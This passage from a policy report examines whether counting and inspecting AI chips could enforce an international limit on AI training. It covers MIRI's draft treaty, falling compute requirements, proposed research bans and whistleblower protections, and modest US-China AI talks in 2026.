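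Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. At the fast end, it would take 28 chips in two years, and inspectors could hardly find every group of chips that small.

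MIRI proposes to address the first problem by bringing existing chips under inspection soon and tracking every new one from the factory. Missing a few chips would matter less than it might seem. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit in 12 days, but that limit is only about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The site would need more than three years to complete a run 100 times larger than the limit.

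To address the second problem, the draft would ban research on training general-purpose AI more efficiently and on training across distant sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of them.

The reply about hidden chips is fairly convincing, at least while few factories make advanced chips. The reply about research is much weaker, because ideas are hard to contain and a small team could work in secret. Barnett also accepts that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Counting chips could probably delay dangerous AI by some years, but it can't support a permanent limit unless governments also find a way to control research.

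### What the United States and China have discussed

Talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments in 2026 have been much more modest. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't mention counting chips, inspecting data centers or limiting training. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

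US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Counting chips wouldn't help verify compliance, because a weapon can use the same chips whether or not a person approves each strike.

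The dialogue could still help the two countries reach a stronger agreement later. Barnett suggests that they start by telling each other where their main AI data centers are. Each probably already knows where the other's largest sites are, so this would reveal little and give both some practice in checking the other's claims. Other host states are not part of these talks, although any limit the two governments agreed on would eventually need their cooperation.
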